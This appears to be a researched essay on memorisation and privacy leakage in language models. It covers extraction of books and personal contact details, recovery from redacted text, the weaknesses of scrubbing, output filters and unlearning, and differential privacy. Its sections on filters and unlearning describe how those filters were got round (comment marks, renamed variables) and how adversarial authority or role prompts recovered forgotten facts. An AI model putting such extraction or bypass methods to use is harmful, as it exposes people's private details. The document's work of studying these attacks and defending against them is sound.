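For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was a probability of 10⁻²¹, which no passage of the newer control book exceeded. A model reaches it by giving the 50 correct tokens in a passage an average probability of about 0.38 each. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The threshold rests on one control book and has no certified false-positive rate, but the result does not depend on its exact value. When Cooper and colleagues raised it 100,000-fold, 55.6% of the book still passed. The method found little memorisation in *Killer Instinct*, another book from the training data, where only one passage met the threshold.

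Much of that text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and someone could obtain it in a realistic number of tries. With a budget of 100,000 tries per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets both conditions word for word, and 18.7% does if up to five tokens may differ.

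A court that wants to know whether the weights contain the book would look at the 68.5%, while a person worried about what strangers can extract from the model would look at the 12.3%. The lower figure assumes that the stranger already has the 50 tokens before each passage, but it covers only random sampling and leaves out what beam search could recover.

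## How much personal information has been extracted

Most of the text in the best-known extractions came from novels, licences and news. Marta Lindqvist is concerned about a phone number, and far fewer studies have counted personal details. The GPT-2 and ChatGPT studies are two that did, and in both, the models produced the text without being given its original opening.

Carlini and colleagues confirmed that GPT-2 had memorised 604 passages. Of these, 46 named individuals in text other than news, and 32 contained contact details, 16 for businesses and 16 for private people. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct.

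Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for anything that looked like a personal detail, including phone numbers, addresses, birthdays, names, social media accounts and web links. They counted a detail as real if it occurred in their nine terabytes of web text. By that test, 16.9% of the outputs, or about 2,500, contained memorised personal details. The researchers put the number of individuals at "dozens", far fewer than the number of outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones. ChatGPT may have invented the details in the rest, but some could be real details from pages missing from the researchers' collection.

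All the confirmed details in both studies came from the public web. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly because studying a model trained on public web text would avoid exposing anyone's secrets. The ChatGPT study counted a detail as real only if it appeared in public text, so it would have classed a private detail as invented.

However, "public" covers a wide range of cases. The person with the five contact details had shared them for a software project, much as Marta gave out her number for ticket sales. GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the pages it came from. Many of the potentially sensitive passages came from sites such as Pastebin, where people post snippets of text. Pastebin was the twelfth most common source in GPT-2's training data.

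### Why retrieval by name matters most

A model may reveal Marta's number unprompted, as in the two tallies. It may also do so when a stranger types the text that originally came before the number, or when the stranger gives only her name. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, were the first to separate the last two cases, which they called memorisation and association.

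Retrieval by name is the most threatening because it lets an attacker choose the victim, whose name the attacker usually knows. Unprompted output exposes whoever happens to come up. Completion requires the original text, and Huang and colleagues point out that this makes it an odd attack. Anyone who has found the words before an email address on a public page can read on to the address, and an attacker normally can't get those words from a private page. The main exception is a document in which someone has blacked out the detail and left the rest.

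### Completing a detail from its original surroundings

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models on emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had made public during an investigation. The models' training data, the Pile, includes these emails. The researchers excluded addresses at Enron itself because a model could guess them from the pattern of first name, dot, last name. This left 3,238 addresses. A model with 2.7 billion weights reproduced 5.5% of them when given the 50 tokens before each address, and 8.8% when given 200.

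Larger models reproduce more contact details. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took contact details from ordinary web pages in the Pile and gave each model the 200 tokens before them. GPT-J, the largest GPT-Neo model, reproduced 726 of 4,695 email addresses, 495 of 3,000 phone numbers and 1,020 of 9,005 Twitter handles. A version of Meta's newer Llama 3.2 that is half the size of GPT-J reproduced 329 of the email addresses and 388 of the phone numbers, although Meta has not confirmed that it trained the model on these pages.

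Nazare and colleagues then paraphrased the prompts in English, and the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and handles. A stranger who knows roughly what the choir's notice was about, but not its wording, would therefore be much less likely to get Marta's number.

Translating the prompts closely reduced extraction less in multilingual models. With prompts in French, Llama 3.2 completed 195 email addresses and 111 phone numbers, while GPT-J, which was trained mostly on English, completed 121 and 18. The researchers searched the web for 600 of their translations and found no copies, so the models had probably learned the details from the English pages. A developer who checks for leaks only in English could miss some.

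### Retrieving a detail from a name

Success rates are far lower when the prompt gives only a name. Huang and colleagues used the prompt "the email address of [name] is", and their best model got one address right out of 3,238. A prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email raised this to 40 addresses, or 1.24%, but the researchers had found that format by looking at the training data.

An attacker who also knows where the victim works can guess their email address much more accurately, though not necessarily because of the model. When Huang and colleagues supplied the part of the address after the @ sign, along with five sample addresses, the best model got 37% right, but a simple rule that combined parts of the person's name got 47%.

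A follow-up paper, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), tested models of up to 20 billion weights and found that success rose with model size. The largest model retrieved 3.3% of email addresses when prompted with the forwarded-email header, and 0.8% of phone numbers when prompted with "call", the person's name and "at". When asked the plain question about an email address, it still got only one right.

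Success also depended on how often the name and the detail occurred close together in the training data. Shao and colleagues combined the two factors in a score:

association score = Σ (weight for the distance × number of occurrences at that distance).

The distance runs from the start of the name to the start of the detail. An occurrence has a weight of 1 within 10 characters and 0.5 at 10 to 20, falling to 0.05 at 100 to 200. When "Marta Lindqvist on" precedes her number, the distance is 19 characters, so the choir's page and four exact copies would give a score of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Even at a score of around 10, a model with 6 billion parameters retrieved fewer than 5% of the Enron email addresses. Marta's number would probably be safe from this attack on that model, but today's largest models are much bigger.

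### Memorised or guessed

A correct address is not always evidence of memorisation, because a model could guess that Marta Lindqvist uses "marta.lindqvist" at Gmail. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, a different group from the one that studied diffusion models, argue that such guesses account for most reported leaks. They measure how much of the detail the prompt already gives away:

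overlap = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the detail / length of the detail.

If a page lists a fax number that differs from the phone number only in the last of ten digits, the overlap is 0.9.

Researchers tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion weights in 32 languages. When the largest model completed an email address from its original surrounding text, the average overlap was 0.90, compared with 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The success rate was close to zero when the overlap was below 0.5. When the prompt contained a name, about 80% of the email addresses the models got right were from Gmail, and most followed common naming patterns. The few phone numbers the models retrieved were all in Russian, and the digits of each also appeared in the person's email address.

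| Study and model size | What the prompt contained | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2.7 billion weights | 200 tokens of original text | 8.8% | Not tested |
| Nazare and colleagues, 6 billion | 200 tokens of original text | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Luo and colleagues, 13 billion | 100 tokens of original text | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| Shao and colleagues, 20 billion | A name in a plain sentence | 0.03% | 0.45% |
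| Shao and colleagues, 20 billion | A name in the most successful wording | 3.31% | 0.81% |
| Luo and colleagues, 13 billion | A name, sometimes with another contact detail | 0.06% | Under 0.01% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated the risk. They have a good case for addresses retrieved from names, but a test by Huang and colleagues suggests that guessing doesn't explain every success. When they repeated their most successful name prompt with addresses that were not in the training data, the success rate fell from 1.24% to 0.19%. Most of the original successes therefore depended on training, even though nearly all of those addresses followed a standard pattern. The overlap rule discards guessable addresses even when the model has also memorised them.

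The phone numbers in Nazare and colleagues' study are also hard to explain as guesses. GPT-J's successes fell from 495 with English prompts to 18 with French ones, although a close translation should keep any digits that the English prompt revealed. Part of the drop may be due to GPT-J's poor French, but most of the English successes probably relied on memorised wording.

### Models fine-tuned on personal records

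Fine-tuned models can leak considerably more without any clues. For *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on human-rights court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They had each model generate 15,000 texts from an empty prompt and used software to tag 21 classes of personal detail. They excluded details that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning.

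| Fine-tuning data | Share of the personal details that came out | Share of generated details that were in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23% | 30% |
| Enron emails | 7% | 35% |
| Healthcare reviews | 14% | 14% |

These figures are for the largest model in the table of results, which has 774 million weights. The second column measures the total leak, and the third shows how far an attacker could trust the output. More than two thirds of the details that the court-case model generated were not in its fine-tuning data. An attacker would do better to stop early, since about half of the details in the first 500,000 tokens were real. Details repeated in the fine-tuning data leaked more often, but only in proportion to the number of copies. Kandpal and colleagues had found a much steeper increase for passages repeated in pretraining data.

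Lukas and colleagues also studied attackers who have a training document with the personal details masked. Their method has the model suggest names for the gap, inserts each one, and picks the name that gives the complete sentence the lowest perplexity. Because it uses the words on both sides of the gap, it recovered up to ten times as many details as an earlier method. If the attacker already has a list of candidates, the model only has to rank them. A court that publishes redacted judgments could therefore expose the people in them by also releasing a model trained on the originals.

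Removing names before fine-tuning leaves other identifying details. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) count any word that occurs in only one person's records as an indirect identifier, such as "vertebra" if only one patient's file contains it. In their tests on medical and legal text, models could memorise such words even after the researchers had removed the direct identifiers, and the identifiers repeated most often leaked most. Such leaks matter legally in Europe because the European Data Protection Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of its revealing personal data is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

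The length of fine-tuning is one of the main factors a company can control. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, divided each set of records in half, trained a model on each half and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to sensitive tokens:

advantage = log p(token, model trained on the record) − log p(token, model trained on the other half).

Both models can learn general patterns, so a large advantage indicates memorisation of the particular record. One test is the medical counterpart of retrieval by name. The researchers added an invented patient number to each real case report, fine-tuned models to give the diagnosis, and then asked for the diagnosis with only the patient number in the prompt.

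Memorisation kept growing after the models stopped improving on new records, and levelled off at about ten times the training needed to reach that point. Stopping training when the models did best on new records prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare details that are hard to predict, as personal details often are. Smaller data sets and larger adjustments to the weights also increased memorisation. When the answer followed from a rule the models could learn, they memorised almost nothing.

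Adding or removing some people's data can also change what a model leaks about others. Mireshghallah and Li cite work by Borkar and colleagues on these "ripple effects". In fine-tuning experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, a canary's exposure similarly depended on how many copies there were of the other canaries. A company that deletes one customer's records therefore can't assume the risk to its other customers stays the same.

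### Keys and passwords in web crawls

Training data also contain secrets published by accident. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. According to Mireshghallah and Li, the security company Truffle Security searched the archive's December 2024 crawl and found about 12,000 working passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to online services). About 63% of these secrets appeared on more than one page.

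The count measures how much models could memorise, not how much any of them did, since developers filter these pages and use only some of them. But models can memorise such strings. GPT-2 memorised one random-looking string of 87 characters that appeared just ten times in the training data, all in the same document. Earlier, in *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues trained small models on individual Enron employees' emails, some of which contained social security and credit card numbers. The models memorised three of these secrets.

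### Is leakage from pretraining overrated?

Mireshghallah and Li call verbatim regurgitation of pretraining data "overrated" as a threat. They argue that developers train models on huge, varied datasets and make few passes over them, so models rarely memorise text that occurs fewer than four times. They add that much of the data is public anyway. They regard the risks from fine-tuning as real, which fits the results above.

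Mireshghallah and Li are broadly right about rare text, since Kandpal and colleagues found that models hardly ever produced strings that occurred once in the training data. But the GPT-2 study they cite for the threshold of four doesn't establish it. In a test on Reddit links from a single document, GPT-2 produced every link that occurred at least 33 times and none of the listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer. Another string was memorised with only ten copies, so the boundary varies. People also can't easily judge their own risk by counting the web pages that contain a detail, because one page can repeat it many times.

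The book results show that pretraining can leave a whole novel in a model's weights. They are still consistent with the argument about rare text, because *Harry Potter* is among the most copied books on the web, while Marta's notice is on a handful of pages.

Mireshghallah and Li's argument is harder to make for people whose details recur online. Shao and colleagues found that extraction succeeded much more often for names and addresses that frequently occur together, but suggested that such information may no longer be private, like a celebrity's birthday. That is reasonable for celebrities and for a shop's telephone number. It is much less reasonable for someone whose home address harassers have posted on dozens of sites, or whose email signature appears on every page of a mailing-list archive, because repetition doesn't show that the person agreed to the copying.

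The low success rates of extraction from a name alone support Mireshghallah and Li's view for most people, at least with the models researchers have tested. A search engine would usually be a faster way to find a number that is still online. The argument is weaker for people whose details have been widely copied or who have had a page taken down.

None of these studies identifies a person who was harmed because someone extracted their details from a model. The researchers deliberately worked with public data and hid the details they found, so their experiments were unlikely to produce such a case. Victims would also have trouble tracing the harm to a model. If a stranger rang Marta, she could not tell whether her number had come from a language model, a search engine or the choir's old page.

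Some of the potentially harmful outputs were not accurate copies of training text. In one, GPT-2 described the real murder of a woman in 2013 and named as the killer someone who had died in an unrelated nightclub shooting. It had memorised fragments about both events but made up the accusation, so a search for copied training text would not have found it.

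## Defences against memorisation and what they protect

A developer can act at several points to keep strangers from getting Marta Lindqvist's number out of a model. Before training, it can delete the number or the extra copies of the notice. During training, it can limit how much any one piece of text changes the weights. After training, it can try to erase the number from the weights, or check the model's output before a user sees it.

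### Scrubbing

Scrubbing software tags words in the training text that look like personal details, then deletes or replaces them. Some taggers match fixed patterns, such as a run of ten digits. Others are classifiers trained on text in which people have marked the sensitive words.

Scrubbing works best for details with a standard format, so a scrubber would probably catch Marta's number. Brown and colleagues point out that small changes in format can get past one, as when people write some of the digits as words or give an email address as "first initial last name at gmail dot com". Many secrets have no format at all. In the conversation between Alice and Bob, the secret is Alice's divorce, and Bob's reply reveals it only by asking about custody of the children. To flag that reply as sensitive, the software would have to use the fact that custody disputes usually follow separations.

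Format is also a poor guide to what needs protecting. The numbers for the choir's box office and Marta's mobile have the same format, but only Marta's belongs to a private person. The identifying details in Saltmarsh's posts have no set format. A sauce, a gun and a sea fog are each harmless, but together they identify a city. Brown and colleagues note that removing every word that might contribute to such an inference would leave almost no text to train on.

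### Deduplication

Deduplication software finds passages that occur more than once in the training data and keeps one copy of each. Models memorise repeated text much more readily, so deduplication is effective for the effort it takes. Marta would benefit a lot if only one copy of the choir's notice remained.

The remaining copy may still end up in the weights, and the software only removes copies that look alike. If a listings site reworded the notice, its version stays in the data with Marta's number. Brown and colleagues give the larger example of the Panama Papers, leaked files on shell companies that more than 300 journalists discussed among themselves for a year before publishing. A training set built from the journalists' emails would have contained the same secret names many times, in messages that were not copies of one another.

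### Output filters

A filter compares what the model is about to output with the training data and blocks matches. GitHub's Copilot, which completes programmers' code, offers one as an option. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested this filter and found that it blocked suggestions that shared roughly 150 characters with a training example.

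They also built a stricter filter, MemFree. Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete a ten-token string from the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. Searching hundreds of gigabytes at every step would be too slow, so MemFree looks the string up in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a string it contains. For the Pile, the table took up 1.6 gigabytes when it held only repeated strings and 40.5 gigabytes when it held all strings.

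MemFree blocked every string in its table, but GPT-Neo models still produced text that a reader would call copied. When MemFree blocks a token, the model uses another, perhaps "&" for "and" or a misspelling, and then continues the memorised passage. One such change every ten tokens is enough to avoid the block. Copilot's blocking option also let altered copies through. It stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the game Quake, but when the researchers put a comment mark in front of each line, Copilot wrote out the whole function as comments. When they gave the variables French names, it continued in French.

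In the worst case, counting near-copies doubled the share of passages that Ippolito and colleagues classed as memorised. They warn that their similarity threshold may count too many passages or too few. The ten-token rule could also miss Marta's phone number if a model put it in a new sentence, because the output might never match ten tokens in a row. In the experiments, the table held only strings that occurred at least ten times, so her notice would not have been in it.

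### Unlearning

Unlearning alters a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text. According to *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?*, researchers developed it because people in the EU can ask a company to delete their personal data, and retraining a large model for each request would be extremely expensive.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods for making a language model forget training data. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Two methods used the prompt and left the weights unchanged, and these did badly on the standard test once there were ten authors to forget. The other four changed the weights, for instance by training the model to give the original answers a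 lower probability or to prefer plausible false ones.

The standard test of unlearning compares the altered model's behaviour with that of a model trained only on the remaining authors, and a score near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart. With two authors to forget, three of the four methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999, and the fourth scored 0.765. Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model write prompts to recover the forgotten answers and rewrite the prompts that failed. Some prompts claimed authority, some assigned the model a role, and some rephrased the question. A third model judged whether each reply revealed the answer. The attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the model with no unlearning.

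Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), which announced the study in November, describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The gap is probably real, but the percentages are only a rough guide to its size. The judging model counted a reply as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judging model on seven. Two of the other three were wrong answers that the model had counted as leaks. Some answers could also be guessed. In the paper's main example, the fact presented as remembered is that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Running the same attacks on a model that had never seen the two authors would show how often guessing succeeds.

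The form of the question mattered too. Plain questions translated into seven languages recovered an answer only 2.95% of the time. However, that figure measures word overlap with a reference answer, unlike the other results, and could miss a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese if the reference was in English.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues more generally that many such tests add new information to the model, so they cannot distinguish what survived unlearning from what the test supplied. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that several groups have restored forgotten answers by fine-tuning a model on data that contained none of them, and the objection has less force against these results. A company could restore answers this way by accident in a routine update. Even a fact that is really gone may be recoverable, since *Do LLMs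 Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can infer it from related knowledge that remains.

### The definition of differential privacy

The defences described so far all require someone to anticipate the form of the secret or of the attack. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, avoids this by limiting how much any single record can affect the model, whatever the record contains.

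Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

This means that adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 2, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4. Suppose training without Marta's page has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that recites her number, perhaps by a lucky guess. Including the page can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

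S can be any set of models, including the set of all models for which a given membership test returns "yes". The definition therefore limits every membership test, including ones nobody has invented. At ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can find more than about 7.4% of the members.

### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually meet the definition with a training method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient, a list with one number for each weight, which gives the direction that would lower the average loss on a batch of text. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

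1. Choose the batch at random, so that each training sequence has the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each sequence in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every entry, divide by the batch size B and change the weights accordingly.
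5. Keep an account of the privacy lost over all the steps, to make sure the total stays within the chosen ε and δ.

Steps 2 to 4 give

update direction = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length and the noise for each weight comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. Clipping means that one sequence can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Something that thousands of sequences have in common, such as a rule of grammar, produces gradients that point the same way and add up to far more than the noise.

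Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, shows the scale this requires. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a σ of about 0.61. Across a billion weights, noise of that size has a total length of about 19,000 × C, as much as 19,000 sequences could contribute if their gradients all pointed in the same direction. The noise would be far larger than the summed gradient of a small batch. Google used about 518,000 sequences per batch and shortened each to 1,024 tokens to keep the computation manageable.

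Because the batches were chosen at random, an attacker can't know which training steps used a given sequence, and this uncertainty lowers the privacy loss calculated in step 5. The training data came to 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence had about a one in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch and was used in only about four of the 100,000 steps. The total privacy loss was ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

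### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person or a document. Google's software combined short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. If the same sequence occurs twice, each occurrence counts as a separate record.

If k records contain the same secret, the bound weakens from ε to kε, because removing each one can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε. The table shows the effect at ε = 2 and leaves out δ, which stays negligible for up to five copies.

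| Copies of the secret | Largest factor | Ceiling on a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 7 | about 1.2 million | No limit |

Marta's number is on the choir's page and, say, four listings sites, so the fourth row applies to her. The chance that a model recites her number is at most 2.2% and may be much lower, but with this many copies, the guarantee gives her little assurance. The seventh copy matters because Google gave some sources extra weight, so the same document could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three.

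### VaultGemma's cost and its memorisation

Clipping and noise also make it harder for a model to learn. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. The figures are scores on four standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
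| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues report that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The largest drop in performance is on TriviaQA, which tests recall of individual facts.

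In return, they found no exact or approximate copies when they ran the standard extraction test on about a million passages from across the training sources. Every other Gemma model they compared had a detectable rate of copying.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) reports a very different result for passages chosen because models were likely to have memorised them. Each of the 14,460 passages occurs at least five times in the Pile and has only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy. With five tries per passage, the rates were 9.8% and 13.6%.

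Both results can be true because they describe different text. Most passages in a broad sample are rare, and models hardly ever reproduce those, with or without differential privacy. Diwan and colleagues chose passages for which VaultGemma's guarantee is weak or empty, since text that occurs five times in the Pile probably occurs far more often in 13 trillion tokens. However, finding nothing in a million passages suggests a true rate below about 3 in a million, so if VaultGemma completed 7.6% of all much-repeated passages, the broad sample could have included only about 40 of them. More likely, the sample contained more, and ordinary repeated text is harder to extract than the passages Diwan and colleagues chose, which came from a benchmark built for extraction.

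Some of the 7.6% may also be good guesses. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data and ran no comparison with unseen text. In the GPT-Neo study, GPT-2 completed about 6% of repeated Pile passages without having been trained on the Pile. Guessing can't explain every case, though. VaultGemma completed a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that looks random, when given the first half, and the chance of guessing the second half is less than one in 10²³. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B is also hard to interpret because Gemma 2 2B is twice the size and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size as VaultGemma but had different training data, completed 10.7%.

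Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of 200 replies matched real people, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had memorised their details.

### Private training and invented facts

A model that has not learned a fact may make one up. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models wrote encyclopedia articles on given topics, and software split these into single claims and checked each against the real article. On science topics, the real article supported 39.5% of claims from VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, and 50.3% of those from Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although all the real articles were written after it was trained. People also checked some articles from another model and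 found more unsupported claims when it had been fine-tuned with differential privacy than without.

Noise during training flattens a model's probabilities, giving wrong tokens a larger share. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on facts about the capitals of fictional places to find out how often a fact must recur before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances.

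These thresholds would not apply directly to VaultGemma, which has a stricter ε but evidently did learn some repeated text. Its very large batches make the noise relatively smaller. Both models have the same underlying problem, because DP-SGD cannot distinguish a rare fact that users want from one that somebody wants kept private. A private model asked for Marta's number might well answer with an invented one, which would protect her but harm whoever has that number.

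### A protected record and a person's expectations

Differential privacy guarantees a person that the model will be nearly the same whether or not their record is in the training data. This is useful if their record contains everything sensitive about them and nobody else's record contains any of it. Brown and colleagues argue that these conditions rarely hold for language. In one of their examples, an Enron employee emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. She wrote none of Enron's email, so a guarantee covering everything any one employee had written would apply to her husband and his colleague but not to her.

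Redefining the record does not solve this. A single sentence is too small, since other sentences repeat the secret. Treating all of a person's messages as one record is still not enough, because friends discuss the secret among themselves. The ideal record would be the secret itself, wherever it appears, but then someone would have to find every mention of it, which is the same problem that makes scrubbing fail. The guarantee also weakens with each additional record that contains the secret, even though the secret does not become less sensitive as more people learn it. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text whose authors meant it for the public.

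Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2024), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, criticise a common way of avoiding the loss of performance seen in VaultGemma. A company takes a model pretrained in the ordinary way on web text, uses differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on customers' messages, and advertises the result as private. In their example, a man called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company assures him that its guarantee is excellent, with ε = 0.1, and that his number came from the pretraining data, because he had once posted it alongside some technical documents. GPT-2 does in fact complete the number of a man who had posted it in this way.

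The company's answer is accurate, but few people in Peter's position would accept it. Tramèr and colleagues reject the argument that the leak happened when he posted the number. They compare the model to someone who collects scattered details about a person and publishes them in one convenient place. In other cases, the people concerned had published nothing. GPT-2's training data included a log of a chat several thousand messages long, whose participants probably did not know it was being recorded. Tramèr and colleagues worry that calling such models private will damage trust in differential privacy where it is used properly, as in the US census.

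Neither paper argues for abandoning differential privacy. Brown and colleagues accept that training a model with it is better for the individual than training the same model without it, and that real leakage is often well below the proven bound. Tramèr and colleagues write that the guarantee has a precise meaning for a model trained this way from the start. Filters and unlearning methods offer no equivalent guarantee. The evidence for them covers only the attacks that someone has tried, and both have failed when researchers reworded a prompt. With differential privacy, a hospital that holds exactly one record per patient can give each patient a limit on leakage that will also hold against future attacks.

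For web text, the limit depends heavily on how well the data is deduplicated before training. If a developer removed the four copies of the choir's notice and then trained with ε = 2, the factor for Marta would fall from about 22,000 to 7.4. Each reworded notice that the deduplication software missed would multiply the factor by another 7.4.

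## How far memorisation dominates the research, and why

Mireshghallah and Li counted AI privacy papers from eight leading conferences between 2016, the year DP-SGD was introduced, and 2025. ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS cover machine learning, ACL and EMNLP cover language processing, and USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS cover computer security. Researchers in these fields publish much of their most important work at conferences.

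### Counting 1,322 papers

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first picked out the papers on AI privacy. To qualify, a paper had to involve modern methods such as deep learning or language models, and study the privacy of AI systems themselves rather than the use of AI for general security problems. That left 1,322 papers. GPT-4.1 then matched each one to one of five ways personal data can get out, using a list of research topics that Mireshghallah and Li had drawn up for each. The paper counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

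| How the data gets out | Research topics counted | Share | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | Membership inference, extraction, attribute inference attacks, model theft, differential privacy, unlearning | 48.4% | 640 |
| Exposure of users' chats | Audits of prompt collection, side channels, computing on encrypted data, federated learning, models that run on the user's device | 43.6% | 576 |
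| Attribute inference | Profiling of users, locating photographs, countermeasures | 5.8% | 77 |
| Leakage from context | Contextual integrity, prompt injection, leaks from retrieved documents and from agents | 2.0% | 26 |
| Aggregation of public facts | Extracting personal information from public data, cyberattacks | 0.2% | 3 |

Model theft means using the outputs of a company's model to rebuild it. Federated learning trains one model across many devices or organisations without collecting their data in one place. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read.

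To check the first step, two of the researchers labelled 150 papers themselves. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on all 50 papers from security conferences, all 50 from language conferences and 48 of the 50 from machine-learning conferences. For the second step, they checked another 50 papers and agreed with 48 of the labels.

This check is good enough for the two large categories, but it barely tests the small ones. A random sample of 50 would contain about one paper on leakage from context and most likely none on aggregation. An error rate of 4% would mean about 53 wrong labels in the whole collection, nearly twice the number of papers in the two smallest categories together. Even if all 53 mislabelled papers belonged in the three small categories, the combined share of those categories would rise only from 8% to 12%. A sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate as high as 14%, but even that rate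 would raise the combined share to at most 22%.

The imbalance is much greater in some fields than in others. The three small categories account for 4.4% of papers from machine-learning conferences, 13.4% from security conferences and 20% from language conferences. The overall figure is 8%, so machine-learning conferences must have supplied at least about 60% of the papers. If the three fields were weighted equally, the overall figure would be 12.6%.

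### What the 92% figure includes

Help Net Security's news article about the count, *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way*, reports that 92% of the papers dealt with just two areas. This figure adds the first two rows of the table, and only the first row concerns memorisation. Memorisation is the largest topic, but it accounts for less than half of the papers. Mireshghallah and Li go further than their own count supports when they write that researchers have fixated "almost exclusively" on verbatim memorisation and extraction.

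Even 48.4% overstates the share of work on how language models memorise personal text. The category includes model theft, which exposes a company's product rather than anybody's personal data. It also covers machine learning in general, so it would include the membership tests that Shokri and colleagues ran on shopping records and Carlini and colleagues ran on small photographs. The published figures do not give a separate share for papers on language models. More than half of the period had passed by the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

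The second row has a similar problem. Researchers introduced federated learning in 2017, years before there were popular chatbots whose logs could leak. Mireshghallah and Li count this work as protection for chats because a company that never collects conversations cannot expose them. They acknowledge that such methods can reduce performance and convenience too much, and that chatbot companies will probably keep collecting data centrally. The share of papers that deal with how today's companies obtain consent, store conversations and lose control of them must therefore be far below 43.6%.

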